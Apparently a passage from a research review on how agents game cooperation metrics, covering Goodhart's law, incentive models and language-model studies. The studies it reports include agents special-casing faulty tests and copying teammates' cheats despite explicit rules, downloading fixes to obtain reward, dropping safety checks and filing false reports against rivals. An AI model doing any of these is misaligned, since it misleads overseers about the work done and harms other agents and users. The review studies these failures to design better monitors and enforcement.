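Whether hiding a decline counts as gaming depends on the baseline. Suppose an agent keeps v at 5 but lets h fall from 5 to 2. Welfare falls from 25 to 10, while the metric M stays at 5. Compared with the agent's earlier conduct, this isn't gaming, because M hasn't risen. But if the agent had split the same seven units of effort evenly, the metric would be 3.5 and welfare 12.25. Compared with that even split, putting five units where the monitor can count them raises the metric and lowers welfare, so it is gaming. The definition can be applied with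 any baseline, so the monitor has to choose the right one.

A change that raises the metric enormously and welfare by a hair would count as honest, which is harder to defend.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reformulated the idea and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. The familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this can happen.

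Regressional Goodhart requires only noise. If a score is the sum of quality and luck, a monitor that picks the highest-scoring groups also picks lucky ones. If quality and luck are normally distributed with equal variance, a group that scores 20 points above average is expected to be only 10 points above average in quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest form to deal with, since a monitor can discount high scores in advance. Heavy-tailed errors are more dangerous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme quality, the metric and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top scorers.

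Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimizing for a metric pushes a system outside the range where the metric was reliable. In the GovSim lake, a larger monthly catch is better up to 50 tons, but a catch above that depletes the stock.

In the causal form, the monitor's own intervention breaks the link between the metric and cooperation. Suppose groups that cooperate well also exchange more messages, and the monitor orders every group to send more. If the messages were only a by-product of cooperation, the count goes up and nothing else improves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answers that are long because they are informative, where selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better.

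Adversarial Goodhart involves other agents with goals of their own. The standard story, possibly a legend, is that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treats this form as unlikely in its experiments because the models were too weak to manipulate their metric on purpose. Models have become far more capable since then.

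Gaming by agents who know how the monitor judges them is adversarial, but that label only identifies who causes the collapse. The other three labels describe how it happens, and an agent can cause it in any of these ways, by repeating a noisy test until it gets lucky, pushing a metric beyond its reliable range, or setting the number directly. The agent that puts all ten units into visible contributions is pushing the metric beyond its reliable range.

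### What several agents add

Because the definition changes one participant's behaviour at a time, it can miss harm that only a combination of changes produces. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, models agents that are each judged by their own output xᵢ. Their shared goal is worth

a + (sum of all xᵢ) as long as the sum is at most T, and

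a − (sum of all xᵢ) beyond that.

Suppose a is 100, T is 50, and five agents each produce 9, so the goal is worth 145. If one agent raises its output to 11, the goal rises to 147, which is a real improvement. If all five do, the sum is 55, which exceeds T, and the goal drops to 45. Manheim calls this accidental steering and gives the example of overfishing in several regions, where each group sees only its local fish and the whole population collapses at a threshold nobody was monitoring.

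In the reverse case, no agent can raise the metric alone, but two can together. If a monitor counts handovers in Overcooked, for example, two players can raise the count by passing an onion back and forth. Cooperation metrics are especially open to this because they often count interactions.

Kim and colleagues use a separate measure for joint action, the "price of cooperation", which is the relative change in welfare when a coalition changes its behaviour. It is positive for useful cooperation and negative for harmful collusion. But the formula doesn't include the metric, so it can't show whether the collusion would fool a monitor.

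Gaming can also build up over many small steps. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes a scheduling system in which language-model agents edit a shared timetable, and the system accepts only edits that improve a local quality score. Rodriguez warns that a series of accepted edits could exploit weaknesses in the score that no single edit reveals. The warning is an argument rather than an experimental finding, but the risk follows from checking edits one at a time.

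### Why gaming pays

An agent can end up putting all its effort into visible contributions without being dishonest. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why with a model of an employer who can measure one part of a job but not another. The worker's pay is a fixed sum plus α times measured output. Both tasks are equally tiring, and the worker likes working up to a point. Under fixed pay alone, the worker therefore still puts in some effort and is happy to divide it as the employer asks.

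But if α is positive, an extra hour earns something only when the worker spends it on the measured task, so the unmeasured task gets no attention. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer does best by setting α to zero. This is true no matter how accurately the employer can measure the first task, and even if the worker doesn't mind risk.

In the ten-unit example, a bonus of one cent per visible contribution reduces welfare as much as a large bonus does. With either bonus, the agent chooses v = 10 and welfare is 0. If the agent received fixed pay and were asked to split its effort evenly, welfare would be 25.

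That all-or-nothing result depends on the agent having no stake in welfare. Suppose instead that it receives a fifth of welfare plus a bonus b for each visible contribution. Its best choice is v = 5 + 2.5b, up to the maximum of 10. Welfare is 24 with a bonus of 0.4 (v = 6), 18.75 with a bonus of 1 (v = 7.5), and 0 with a bonus of 2 (v = 10). Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that rewarding the measured task is more attractive if doing it makes the unmeasured one easier.

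Cooperative work is often harder to measure than individual work. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that when people divide their time between individual projects and teamwork, rewarding the individual projects can draw effort away from the team. They also cite evidence that electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff, rather than independent representatives, where individual sales were hard to measure. This fits the model's prediction about how firms organise work, but it is only indirect evidence about how workers would have responded to a bonus.

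Agents have no reason to game a metric that a monitor reads but never acts on. Paying agents according to their scores favours whatever behaviour raises the score, and so does replacing the lowest-scoring agents or training agents on the score.

### How easily can agents game a metric?

Kim and colleagues propose a manipulability index to answer this. For each participant and each change it could make, calculate

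max(0, ΔM) / (max(0, ΔW) + ε),

where ΔM and ΔW are the resulting changes in the metric and in welfare, and ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. The index is the largest value over all participants and changes, and over all the situations the monitor wants to consider. A high value should mean that the metric can move a long way without a comparable gain in welfare.

The paper proves that if the index is zero, any change that raises the metric also raises welfare. This is trivially true, because the denominator is always positive and so the index is zero only when no change raises the metric at all. A metric that is always 7 therefore gets a perfect score. For an ideal metric, identical to welfare, the index in the example is almost 1. Moving from v = 3 to v = 5 raises both the metric and welfare by 4, so with ε = 0.01 the index is 4/4.01.

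For changes that are actually gaming, the index depends mainly on the arbitrary choice of ε. Moving from v = 5 to v = 10 raises the metric by 5 and lowers welfare by 25, and the index is 500 if ε is 0.01 and 5,000 if it is 0.001. The welfare loss doesn't affect the result because the formula divides by welfare gained, although the paper's introduction describes the index as metric gain per unit of welfare loss.

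A more useful number would be the most the metric can rise without any gain in welfare. It would be 0 for the ideal metric and 5 for the visible count, starting from an even split. It would also be 0 for the metric stuck at 7, so a monitor would have to check separately that the metric rises when welfare does.

### What does gaming cost?

The price of gaming is the share of attainable welfare that gaming destroys:

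(W without gaming − W with gaming) / W without gaming.

In the example, the price is 4% when the agent moves to v = 6, 36% at v = 8 and 100% at v = 10. The price is easier to interpret than the manipulability index, but it depends on the baseline the monitor uses. Kim and colleagues found a price of −32% in an experiment on handwritten characters, where malicious clients sent corrupted updates and the server used a defence against them. Welfare was 0.38 without the attack and 0.50 with it. They sensibly warn against concluding that the attack was beneficial. The baseline was poor, possibly because the defence had suppressed honest updates.

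The baseline also matters in an experiment that added random noise to the updates, as a server might do to protect privacy. The reported price of gaming doubled from 5.5% to 11%, but the comparison was with honest training without noise, and noise lowered welfare even when everyone was honest. When gamed and honest training were compared at the same noise level, gaming lowered accuracy by 5.4 percentage points with no noise and by 6.3 with the most noise.

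The paper also argues that a less manipulable metric has a lower worst-case price, apart from a correction term for differences between the two situations. But its proof only shows that an upper limit on the price falls, which doesn't guarantee that the price itself falls.

### A collapse that the metric revealed

Kim and colleagues simulated a federation with and without gaming. When all clients were honest, welfare, the metric and the participation rate each averaged 0.952. When 30% of clients gamed, welfare fell 66%, to 0.325.

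The metric had fallen to 0.358 and participation to 0.638, although the paper says both still looked healthy. The metric overstated welfare by only 0.033, and anyone who had seen the honest version would have noticed the collapse immediately. The overall change doesn't meet the definition of gaming, which requires the metric to rise. Someone monitoring the system who had never seen the honest version might not realise that 0.358 was poor, but that would be because they lacked a baseline.

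The experiment also hid part of the metric. The overall score combined a public test with a private one that clients couldn't target directly. The researchers reduced the weight of the public test in steps, with 30% of clients gaming throughout.

| Weight of the public test | Metric | Welfare | Gap | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.399 | 0.341 | 0.058 | 0.673 |
| 60% | 0.358 | 0.325 | 0.033 | 0.638 |
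| 20% | 0.320 | 0.309 | 0.011 | 0.603 |

The gap between the metric and welfare almost closed, but only because the metric fell faster than welfare. A monitor minimizing the gap would have picked the setting with the lowest welfare. The paper suggests that relying less on public scores reduced the perceived benefit of contributing honestly, so fewer clients took part.

The result also counts against the supposed link between manipulability and harm. The paper also proves that shifting weight to a private test that clients can't game never raises the manipulability index, yet the price of gaming rose from 64.2% to 67.5%. This isn't a strict counterexample, because the paper doesn't report the index for these runs, but a monitor shouldn't assume that a less manipulable metric means less harm.

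### Is there always a safe level of punishment?

A monitor could also penalise gaming. Kim and colleagues model a participant's payoff as V − αD, where V is its payoff before penalties, D is how much its conduct exposes it to detected violations, and α is the severity of the penalty. They define a lower threshold for α, which is the smallest value that makes harmful gaming unprofitable. Because audits can mistake cooperation for a violation, they also define an upper threshold, which is the largest value at which some welfare-improving cooperation is still worthwhile.

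They claim that the lower threshold never exceeds the upper one. In the last step of the proof, they infer this from a "possibly empty" range of penalties that deter gaming while preserving cooperation. If the range can be empty, the conclusion doesn't follow.

The penalty can fail by stopping cooperation before it stops gaming. Suppose gaming gains an agent 10 and raises D by 1, so deterring it takes an α of 10. Suppose also that the only useful form of cooperation gains each member 2 and raises D by 0.5, because audits sometimes flag it. Members then give up cooperating once α exceeds 4, which is still too low to deter gaming.

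An appendix to the paper adds the assumption that penalties don't fall more heavily on cooperation than on gaming. The example satisfies this, with an exposure of 0.5 for cooperation and 1 for gaming, yet a rising penalty still deters cooperation first. The order depends on the gain per unit of exposure, which is 10 for gaming and 4 for cooperation. A penalty can deter gaming without deterring cooperation if cooperation has the higher ratio, or if audits never flag cooperation.

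In the simulation, raising the penalty from 0.3 to 1.5 hardly changed participation and increased welfare from 0.316 to 0.340, which recovered about 4% of the welfare lost to gaming. The simulation fixed in advance which clients were the gaming type, so it provides little evidence about how many would have switched type under a harsher penalty.

### A score that rose while welfare fell

The paper's clearest case of gaming comes from actual training on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in ten classes. Thirty clients trained a model over 40 rounds. The visible score was accuracy on five classes, and the researchers defined welfare as accuracy on the five hidden classes. In the gaming version, 30% of the clients threw away their images of the hidden classes.

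| | All clients honest | 30% gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Visible score | 0.868 | 0.972 |
| Welfare (hidden classes) | 0.898 | 0.862 |
| Accuracy on all ten classes | 0.877 | 0.888 |

Here the metric rose by 10 points while welfare fell by almost 4, a price of gaming of 4%. Someone watching only the metric would have thought the change was an improvement.

If welfare weights all ten classes equally, the same change was a slight improvement, as the last row shows. Whether it was gaming therefore depends on how welfare is defined, and the researchers acknowledge that their definition is a value judgement. But the visible score was inflated even as a measure of the five visible classes. If the other two scores come from the same evenly balanced test images, accuracy on the visible classes rose only from about 0.86 to 0.91 on those images.

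The gaming clients followed a script, so the experiment shows how gaming affects the numbers but not whether rewards would have led clients to do it. In a follow-up, the visible score gave the hidden classes a weight of 0%, 30% or 60%. The welfare lost to gaming shrank from 5.2 to 3.9 to 2.9 percentage points as the weight rose, and Kim and colleagues emphasise that it didn't disappear. But at a weight of 60%, the scripted behaviour slightly lowered the visible score, from 0.8755 to 0.8740, so clients rewarded for that score would, as a group, have had nothing to gain from continuing.

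The researchers also tested whether a monitor could estimate the price of gaming by auditing only some of the clients. They created six gaming scenarios, measured accuracy on the hidden classes for a random sample of clients, and repeated the sampling many times.

| Share of clients audited | Typical spread of the estimate (percentage points) | Rank correlation with the true prices |
|---|---|---|
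| 10% | 2.2 | 0.77 |
| 25% | 1.1 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.77 |

Larger audits made the estimates more consistent, as expected. With 10% of clients audited, the spread is more than half the size of the 4% effect in the main experiment, so a single small audit could easily miss gaming on that scale or exaggerate it. The rank correlations are less informative because, with six scenarios, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.94. The apparent advantage of auditing a quarter of the clients over half of them may therefore well be chance.

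The researchers also checked how often the estimates led to the wrong decision when the monitor was supposed to intervene at a price above 5%. At every audit size, the estimates caused a false alarm in one of the six scenarios and missed none that required intervention. The false alarms occurred where the true price was close to 5%.

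## Can a team's results stay high after its cooperation has gone?

The clients that gamed the federated learning experiments followed a script, but later studies looked at language models that had none. The number a monitor would most likely watch went up in one study when agents stopped helping each other because they had found a way to succeed without help, and in another when agents copied a teammate's cheating.

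### A warning that only helps someone else

Malenfant built a game in which cooperating means giving something up to discover a danger to another agent. Two agents each have a case with four options. An agent can see how much each of its options is worth, but one of them is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. The team succeeds if both agents choose their most valuable safe option. Suppose one agent's options are worth 13, 8, 6 and 2, and the option worth 13 is unsafe. The agent should choose the one worth 8, but it has no obvious reason to unless the other agent warns it.

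At the start, each agent either answers an easy question about its own case, which earns a local reward, or gives up that reward and pays 0.10 to check the other agent's case. An agent that has checked can post an anonymous warning on a shared board. Then both agents read the board and choose. The game score is

0.35 × (share of agents that earned the local reward) + 0.15 × (share that chose correctly) + 0.50 if both chose correctly − 0.10 × (share that checked).

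Malenfant records each stage separately because agents can fail at any of them. In the table, "warnings used" is the share of agents that received a correct warning and then chose correctly.

| Model | Checks | Warnings used | Team success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90% | 89% | 78% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 51% | 51% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 27% | 2% | 0% |
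| Gemma-2-2B | 78% | 9% | 0% |

Gemma checked often, but what it found rarely led its partner to choose correctly. Some failures were only formatting errors. More than half of the Muse agents gave at least one answer that the game's software couldn't read. When an agent's final choice was unreadable, the software substituted the most valuable option, which was the unsafe one.

### When checking pays

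If each agent can avoid the danger only if warned, and the two agents split the team's reward equally, each agent's payoffs are as follows.

| | The other agent checks | The other agent doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent checks | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Agent doesn't check | 0.50 | 0.35 |

This is a stag hunt. An agent that checks gains 0.05 if the other agent also checks and loses 0.45 if it doesn't, so an agent should check only if it is more than 90% sure that the other will.

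A higher deduction for checking turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. If checking reduces an agent's reward by k, two agents that both check get 0.65 − k each, which is more than they would get if neither checked as long as k is below 0.30. But once k exceeds 0.15, either agent would do better to keep its local reward and let the other check, so mutual checking is no longer an equilibrium. GPT-5.6-Sol kept cooperating beyond that point, checking 80% of the time when k was 0.25, but it checked only 4% of the time when k was 0.40.

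To isolate the incentive, Malenfant scripted the partner so that the team succeeded if the model checked and failed if it didn't. The model received a share α of the team's reward, which was worth 1 in total. Checking therefore earned α but cost k and the local reward of 0.35, so it paid the model only if

α > 0.35 + k.

At a cost of 0.10, the model needed at least 45% of the reward to gain from checking. With a smaller share, checking still benefited the team but not the agent that did it. GPT-5.6-Sol switched between checking and not checking almost exactly at this boundary, with an average error of 0.013 across nine costs. Nemotron-3 Ultra was nearly as close. Claude Opus 4.8 also switched near the boundary, but it checked in 46% of the cases where checking left it worse off, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 98%. Both Claude models answered every question about the payoffs correctly. Fable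 often wrote that it wouldn't trade the other agent's safety for a small gain.

A monitor shouldn't infer too much from such a test, because Fable checked only 27% of the time in the full game, where its partner's conduct and the benefit of a warning were no longer certain.

### Success without the checks

Malenfant then let the models improve their own instructions with GEPA, which leaves the model itself unchanged. The model plays some episodes, reads its scores and an edited record of its moves, and proposes new instructions. GEPA keeps the instructions that raise the game score.

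By design, the unsafe option in every episode was the most valuable one. The agents weren't told this, but they could discover it by comparing episodes. Muse Spark 1.1 did so in all three of its optimisation runs. It wrote instructions for agents to assume that the most valuable option was unsafe and take the second. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of agents that checked fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

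Part of the improvement came from readability, as the share of agents whose answers were all readable rose from 44% to 100%. But teams could also score higher by taking the shortcut, which let them keep their local rewards. A team that took it could score 1.00, while a team that always checked and warned scored 0.55.

Malenfant kept the agents' instructions fixed and changed which options were unsafe. When all four options were equally likely to be unsafe, team success fell to 12.5%. When the least valuable option was always unsafe, team success fell to 0%. The first change was more dangerous, because a quarter of the agents' choices were then unsafe. After the second change, the agents never chose an unsafe option, but they failed because they kept passing over the most valuable option, which had become safe.

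The results for Claude Opus 4.8 are more informative because its three optimisation runs produced different kinds of cooperation. Before the pattern changed, all three sets of instructions achieved 100% success, so success alone could not distinguish the teams. One set told agents to check every time, and its success stayed at 100% under both changes. The other two had almost eliminated checking, and their success fell to 12.5% and then 0%.

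Comparisons with the unoptimised agents are less reliable. Opus checked 90% of the time under the original pattern and almost never under the other two. An agent can't see which pattern applies when it decides whether to check, so the evaluations presumably differed in some other way, such as the wording of the prompts. This doesn't affect the frozen instructions, which were identical under all three patterns.

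### Is it wrong to skip an unnecessary check?

The teams that stopped checking may have been efficient. Checking has a downside, so a team that can avoid the danger without it has no reason to check. The game score supports this explanation more than the fall from 100% to 0% suggests. The table shows what three policies would score, assuming that agents that don't check always earn their local reward. The middle column uses success rates from Malenfant's episodes.

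| What both agents do | Top option always unsafe | Any option equally likely | Bottom option always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check, warn and heed warnings | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Never check, avoid the top option | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Never check, take the top option | 0.35 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

In every column, one of the policies without checks beats checking. Help is often unnecessary too. In a sample of episodes where any option could be unsafe, a check would have changed the best choice in only about 27%. When the bottom option was always unsafe, a check would never have changed the best choice.

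However, the game score does not penalize harm. In the middle column, agents that always take the top option choose the unsafe one a quarter of the time and still score 0.78. If agents lost more than 0.9 points for each unsafe choice they made, checking would earn a higher score.

The efficient team's rule earns the most in the first column but the least under the changed patterns in the other two, so it is efficient only for agents that know which column they are in. Agents that check see the hidden danger each time and would soon notice a change, but agents that have stopped checking, as the efficient team has, can learn about it only from their own failures.

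Skipping checks is therefore reasonable while the pattern holds. Whether it counts as metric gaming depends on whether true welfare includes performance after the pattern changes. Either way, the team's success is no longer evidence that its agents would warn each other.

### Rewarding the warnings that make a difference

Malenfant also proposes a remedy called CREDIT, which aims to reward a check for its effect rather than for the team's success or the number of checks. For every training case, it creates four versions that look identical to the agents but have different unsafe options. No rule based on visible values can succeed in all four. It then replays each version with and without the check and calculates

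value of the check = score with the check − best score without it.

Both scores account for the resources used for checking and the lost local reward. An agent receives credit only if it checks in all four versions and the check raises the score in each. The method first optimises checking, warning and heeding warnings separately, then together.

When given instructions from CREDIT, agents running Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 checked, warned and succeeded in every test episode under all three patterns. Smaller models improved less. OLMo-7B agents checked 99% of the time under the original pattern, but their teams succeeded in only 42% of episodes because agents often didn't send warnings or didn't act on them.

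The causal credit seems to have mattered less than the method's name suggests. If both agents check and warn, the team scores 0.55. If one stops checking, the team scores 0.20 when the other agent chooses wrongly, but 0.775 when it guesses right. Because checking doesn't raise the score in every case, it earns no causal credit. In all three Opus runs, the final instructions earned no causal credit on the validation cases. They met the stopping threshold because the agents reliably checked, warned and heeded warnings, which the method also rewards. An earlier stage favours checking because the worst outcome with a check is better than the worst outcome without one.

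CREDIT also produced agents that check needlessly. When the bottom option was always unsafe, Opus agents still checked every time, although none of their checks improved on the best replay without a check. The method also requires someone who knows the hidden danger and can rerun the episode with a different danger, which is easy in a simulation but rarely possible elsewhere.

Biswas and colleagues tried a simpler version of the same idea in Overcooked. In preliminary experiments, they added their measure of useful handovers to the training of the AI agents, and the agents then made more such handovers without doing worse at the task. The increase alone is weak evidence that the agents had become better partners, because the researchers trained and judged them on the same measure.

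### Training a whole team on its results

Zarov and colleagues trained the model itself on the results of whole teams, instead of optimising an agent's instructions for one task. Copies of the model worked as a chief executive and up to eight specialists, and every copy learned from the team's total reward, with no estimate of individual contributions. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. Cooperation also seemed to improve, since the share of projects in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%.

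The researchers also tested the model in situations outside its training, including the stag hunt and the public goods game described earlier. The table shows some of the other results.

| Measure | Step 50 | In between | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|

| Tokens spent on harming a rival team | 56% | About 2% at steps 150–165 | 10–12% |
| Runs in which agents raised concerns about taking control from humans | 100% | At most 7% from step 100 | At most 7% |
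| Runs in which an agent reported a planned cyberattack | 77% | 20% at step 100 | 0% |
| Engineers who reported an unsafe product to the regulator | 68% | 36–38% at steps 165–170 | 53% |

These results are mixed. Contributions to the public good were 49% at step 50, then collapsed, but recovered to 51% by step 200. Agents also became less spiteful towards rival teams. Reports of the unsafe product didn't change statistically significantly over the whole run. Among the games, cooperation declined most clearly in the stag hunt, where groups at first coordinated in almost all of their three rounds and by the end did so in about half.

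In another scenario, a crew of eight had enough air for six. Until step 190, enough agents always left in time. In 2 of 30 runs at step 200, the crew drew lots, most of those chosen declined to leave, and the air ran out for everyone still aboard.

Zarov and colleagues conclude that cooperation lasted where someone enforced it or where it benefited the agents within the episode, and declined where it depended on trust. Throughout training, the agents almost always refused to take harmful actions themselves, but they became less willing to tell a human in two of the three oversight scenarios.

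The study shows that a team's benchmark scores can rise while its members become less willing to rely on one another in a stag hunt. It can't show that collective rewards caused these changes. The researchers didn't train an agent alone on the same tasks for comparison, so the declines might have happened under individual rewards too.

During training, the researchers made 305 fixes to their tasks, many of them to stop agents from obtaining reward without doing the work. When the researchers blocked one way of doing this, agents often found another. For example, after the researchers removed the solutions from the version history of one set of programming tasks, 24 of 66 teams in one audit downloaded the original code or its fix from the internet. Those 24 teams averaged 0.58 on the task, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

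### How cheating spreads

An agent that cheats on a test gets credit for finished work and leaves the real problem for someone else. Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how this kind of defection spreads between agents in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Most ran on GPT-5.6-Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code specifically to pass a test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. Honest agents either submitted correct code that failed the test or reported the fault. Agents that cheated typically added code that returned the expected wrong answer for that one test.

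Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' submissions from the previous round, usually labeled "accepted" or "rejected". An automatic check accepted any code that passed the visible tests.

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Working alone, told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| In a team with an empty record, not told this | 6% |
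| In a team in the first round, told this | 33% |
| In a team with only honest work in the record | 4% |
| In a team with an accepted cheat in the record | 94% |

The first cases of cheating came from one sentence telling agents how the acceptance check worked, not from being in a team. That sentence was enough to make many agents ignore an explicit rule.

The contrast between 4% and 94% may exaggerate the effect of a teammate's example. Teammates worked on the same problem, and if one agent is tempted to cheat on a problem, the others will be too. Vaid avoided this in other experiments by planting the record. Adding one accepted cheat to it raised cheating from 44% to 96% with GPT-5.6-Luna, from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6-Terra.

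Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated.

Vaid suggests that accepting a cheat shows agents both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. Rejecting the cheat shows them that it isn't allowed, but the cheat is still the only code they can see that passes the test.

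Warnings worked well if they came early enough. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was an accepted cheat. In teams with one unlabelled cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, at 70% compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record the first time. The effect mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with the first agent's notes, with figures of 39% and 32%.

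### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from a single agent. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. The record did not include whether a submission had been accepted.

On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds.

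On the second problem, every network contained a cheater, but no other agent cheated. Vaid counts an agent once per round, so the reported 3,055 agents were about 764 separate ones, but that is still a large group for cheating not to spread at all. The spread of cheating therefore depends heavily on the task, and two problems are too few to show how often it would occur.

The experiments were also limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. They show how readily cheating can spread once it has started, but not how often it starts in ordinary use.

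Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. It is too early to treat this as a stable property of Anthropic's models, because *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite ranking. In its experiments, the older Claude Opus 4.7 readily copied cheats from a teammate's code, while GPT-5.5 almost never did.

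Hu and colleagues used different cheats, taken from small models that had learned to cheat during training. These cheats interfered with the testing software. They also found that cheating could persist after the original cheater had left, because each agent passed its code on to the next. In one chain of agents, the justifications for the cheat became more persuasive.

### What the pass rate would suggest

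In Vaid's experiments, programs written without cheating almost never passed all the visible tests, so the pass rate mostly measured how often agents cheated. A monitor who saw only the pass rate would conclude that agents perform far better once they can see a teammate's successful work, and that the networks working on the first problem were improving every round. The monitor would also conclude that the warnings made agents worse at programming and that Claude Opus 5.5 was the weakest model.

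The error would be harder to notice in ordinary work, where most tests are sound. Suppose one task in twenty has a faulty test and the agents solve all the others. An honest team would pass 95% of its tasks, while a team that cheats on 94% of the faulty tests would pass 99.7%, which looks like a modest improvement in a good team.

Acting on a pass rate that cheating has inflated can make matters worse. Hu and colleagues found that agents that assigned tasks could come to favour cheating teammates without starting to cheat themselves. Honest agents then get less of the work, and the pass rate rises again.

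## What happens when agents supply the data or control the enforcement behind a metric?

Agents themselves produce the complaint counts, reputation scores and numbers of sanctions that record how they respond to one another's conduct. Few complaints, high scores and few sanctions are therefore less reliable signs of cooperative health than they are often taken to be. Ten complaints in a month could mean that agents saw ten offences and reported them all, saw a hundred and reported one in ten, or saw two and made up the other eight.

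### False reports

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let language-model agents report one another for breaking rules in three simulated environments. In one, agents advertise products on social media, and 64 simulated users vote for the posts they like best. In another, pairs of chatbots answer the same request, and simulated users choose between the answers. In the third, agents fish in a shared lake. All three have written rules, for example against deceptive advertising or unsustainable fishing. Under the simplest form of enforcement, any report removed the reported agent for the rest of the 15 rounds.

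Half the agents in each run were misaligned, meaning disposed to act in ways their developers wouldn't want. The researchers created them by fine-tuning a model on harmful advice and insecure code, both unrelated to the games, so that they wouldn't have to tell the agents to misbehave. The good agents were copies of the same model, fine-tuned on sound advice and secure code.

In the fishery, most reports by the fine-tuned bad agents were accurate. In the marketing and chatbot environments, a much larger share of the bad agents' reports were false, and good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to incentives. A marketer gains when any rival is removed, whether or not that rival follows the rules, while a fisher gains most when those who take the most fish are removed. The accurate reports in the fishery are therefore not evidence that these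 agents would report honestly when they could gain by lying.

Another language model judged which agents had broken the rules, and a report counted as false if this judge hadn't flagged the reported agent. A more expensive judge found more violations, so some of the supposedly false reports were probably true. Missed violations are unlikely to explain the gap between good and bad agents, since the same judge assessed both.

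Bad agents prompted instead to win at all costs also filed false reports in the fishery, at a far higher rate. Most of the fishers were gone within three rounds, so the fish stock would have been a poor measure of restraint. Because every report led to a removal, the number of removals measured how many agents had been accused, not how many had done anything wrong.

### Keeping a record of each accuser

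One improvement is to check reports before acting on them. In one version, a small language model examined the accused agent's recent actions, and the system removed the agent only if the model confirmed a violation. False accusers could still try again every round without penalty. A stricter version removed the accuser whenever the model rejected a report, but this also punished good agents for honest mistakes.

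Two further versions keep a reliability score for each agent. If the checker has confirmed v of an agent's reports and rejected f, the agent's reliability is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f),

so a newcomer starts at 2/3. Each report adds the accuser's reliability to the target's suspicion score, and the checker examines the target once that score reaches 2/3. One report from a newcomer is enough. After a single false report, an agent's reliability is only 1/2, and it needs a second accuser to trigger a check.

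An agent can game this score by mixing true and false reports. If it files two true reports for every false one, its reliability stays at 2/3. The more robust version therefore penalizes each false report more than the last, adding 3 to f for the first, 6 for the second, 9 for the third and so on. The table shows how many confirmed reports an agent needs to keep its reliability at 2/3.

| False reports | Confirmed reports needed, equal weights | Confirmed reports needed, escalating penalties |
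|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 90 |
| 10 | 20 | 330 |

Ye and Steinhardt compared the mechanisms by how much faster they removed violators than compliant agents. Random removal would score 1, and a score of 2 means roughly that a mechanism removed twice as large a share of violators as of compliant agents. In the next table, the three middle columns cover the fine-tuned agents. The last column gives the lowest score across 12 settings, including some with agents prompted to win at all costs or to abuse the reporting system.

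| Mechanism | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery | Lowest of 12 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on any report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Check every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Check, and remove false accusers | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Reliability, equal weights | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| Reliability, escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

Removing false accusers usually worked best against agents whose prompts encouraged abuse, but it did worse than chance against the fine-tuned chatbots. Escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, and in eight they needed less checking than a system that checked every report. According to the paper, the best mechanism still removed some compliant agents, but half as many as the simplest one when both removed the same share of violators.

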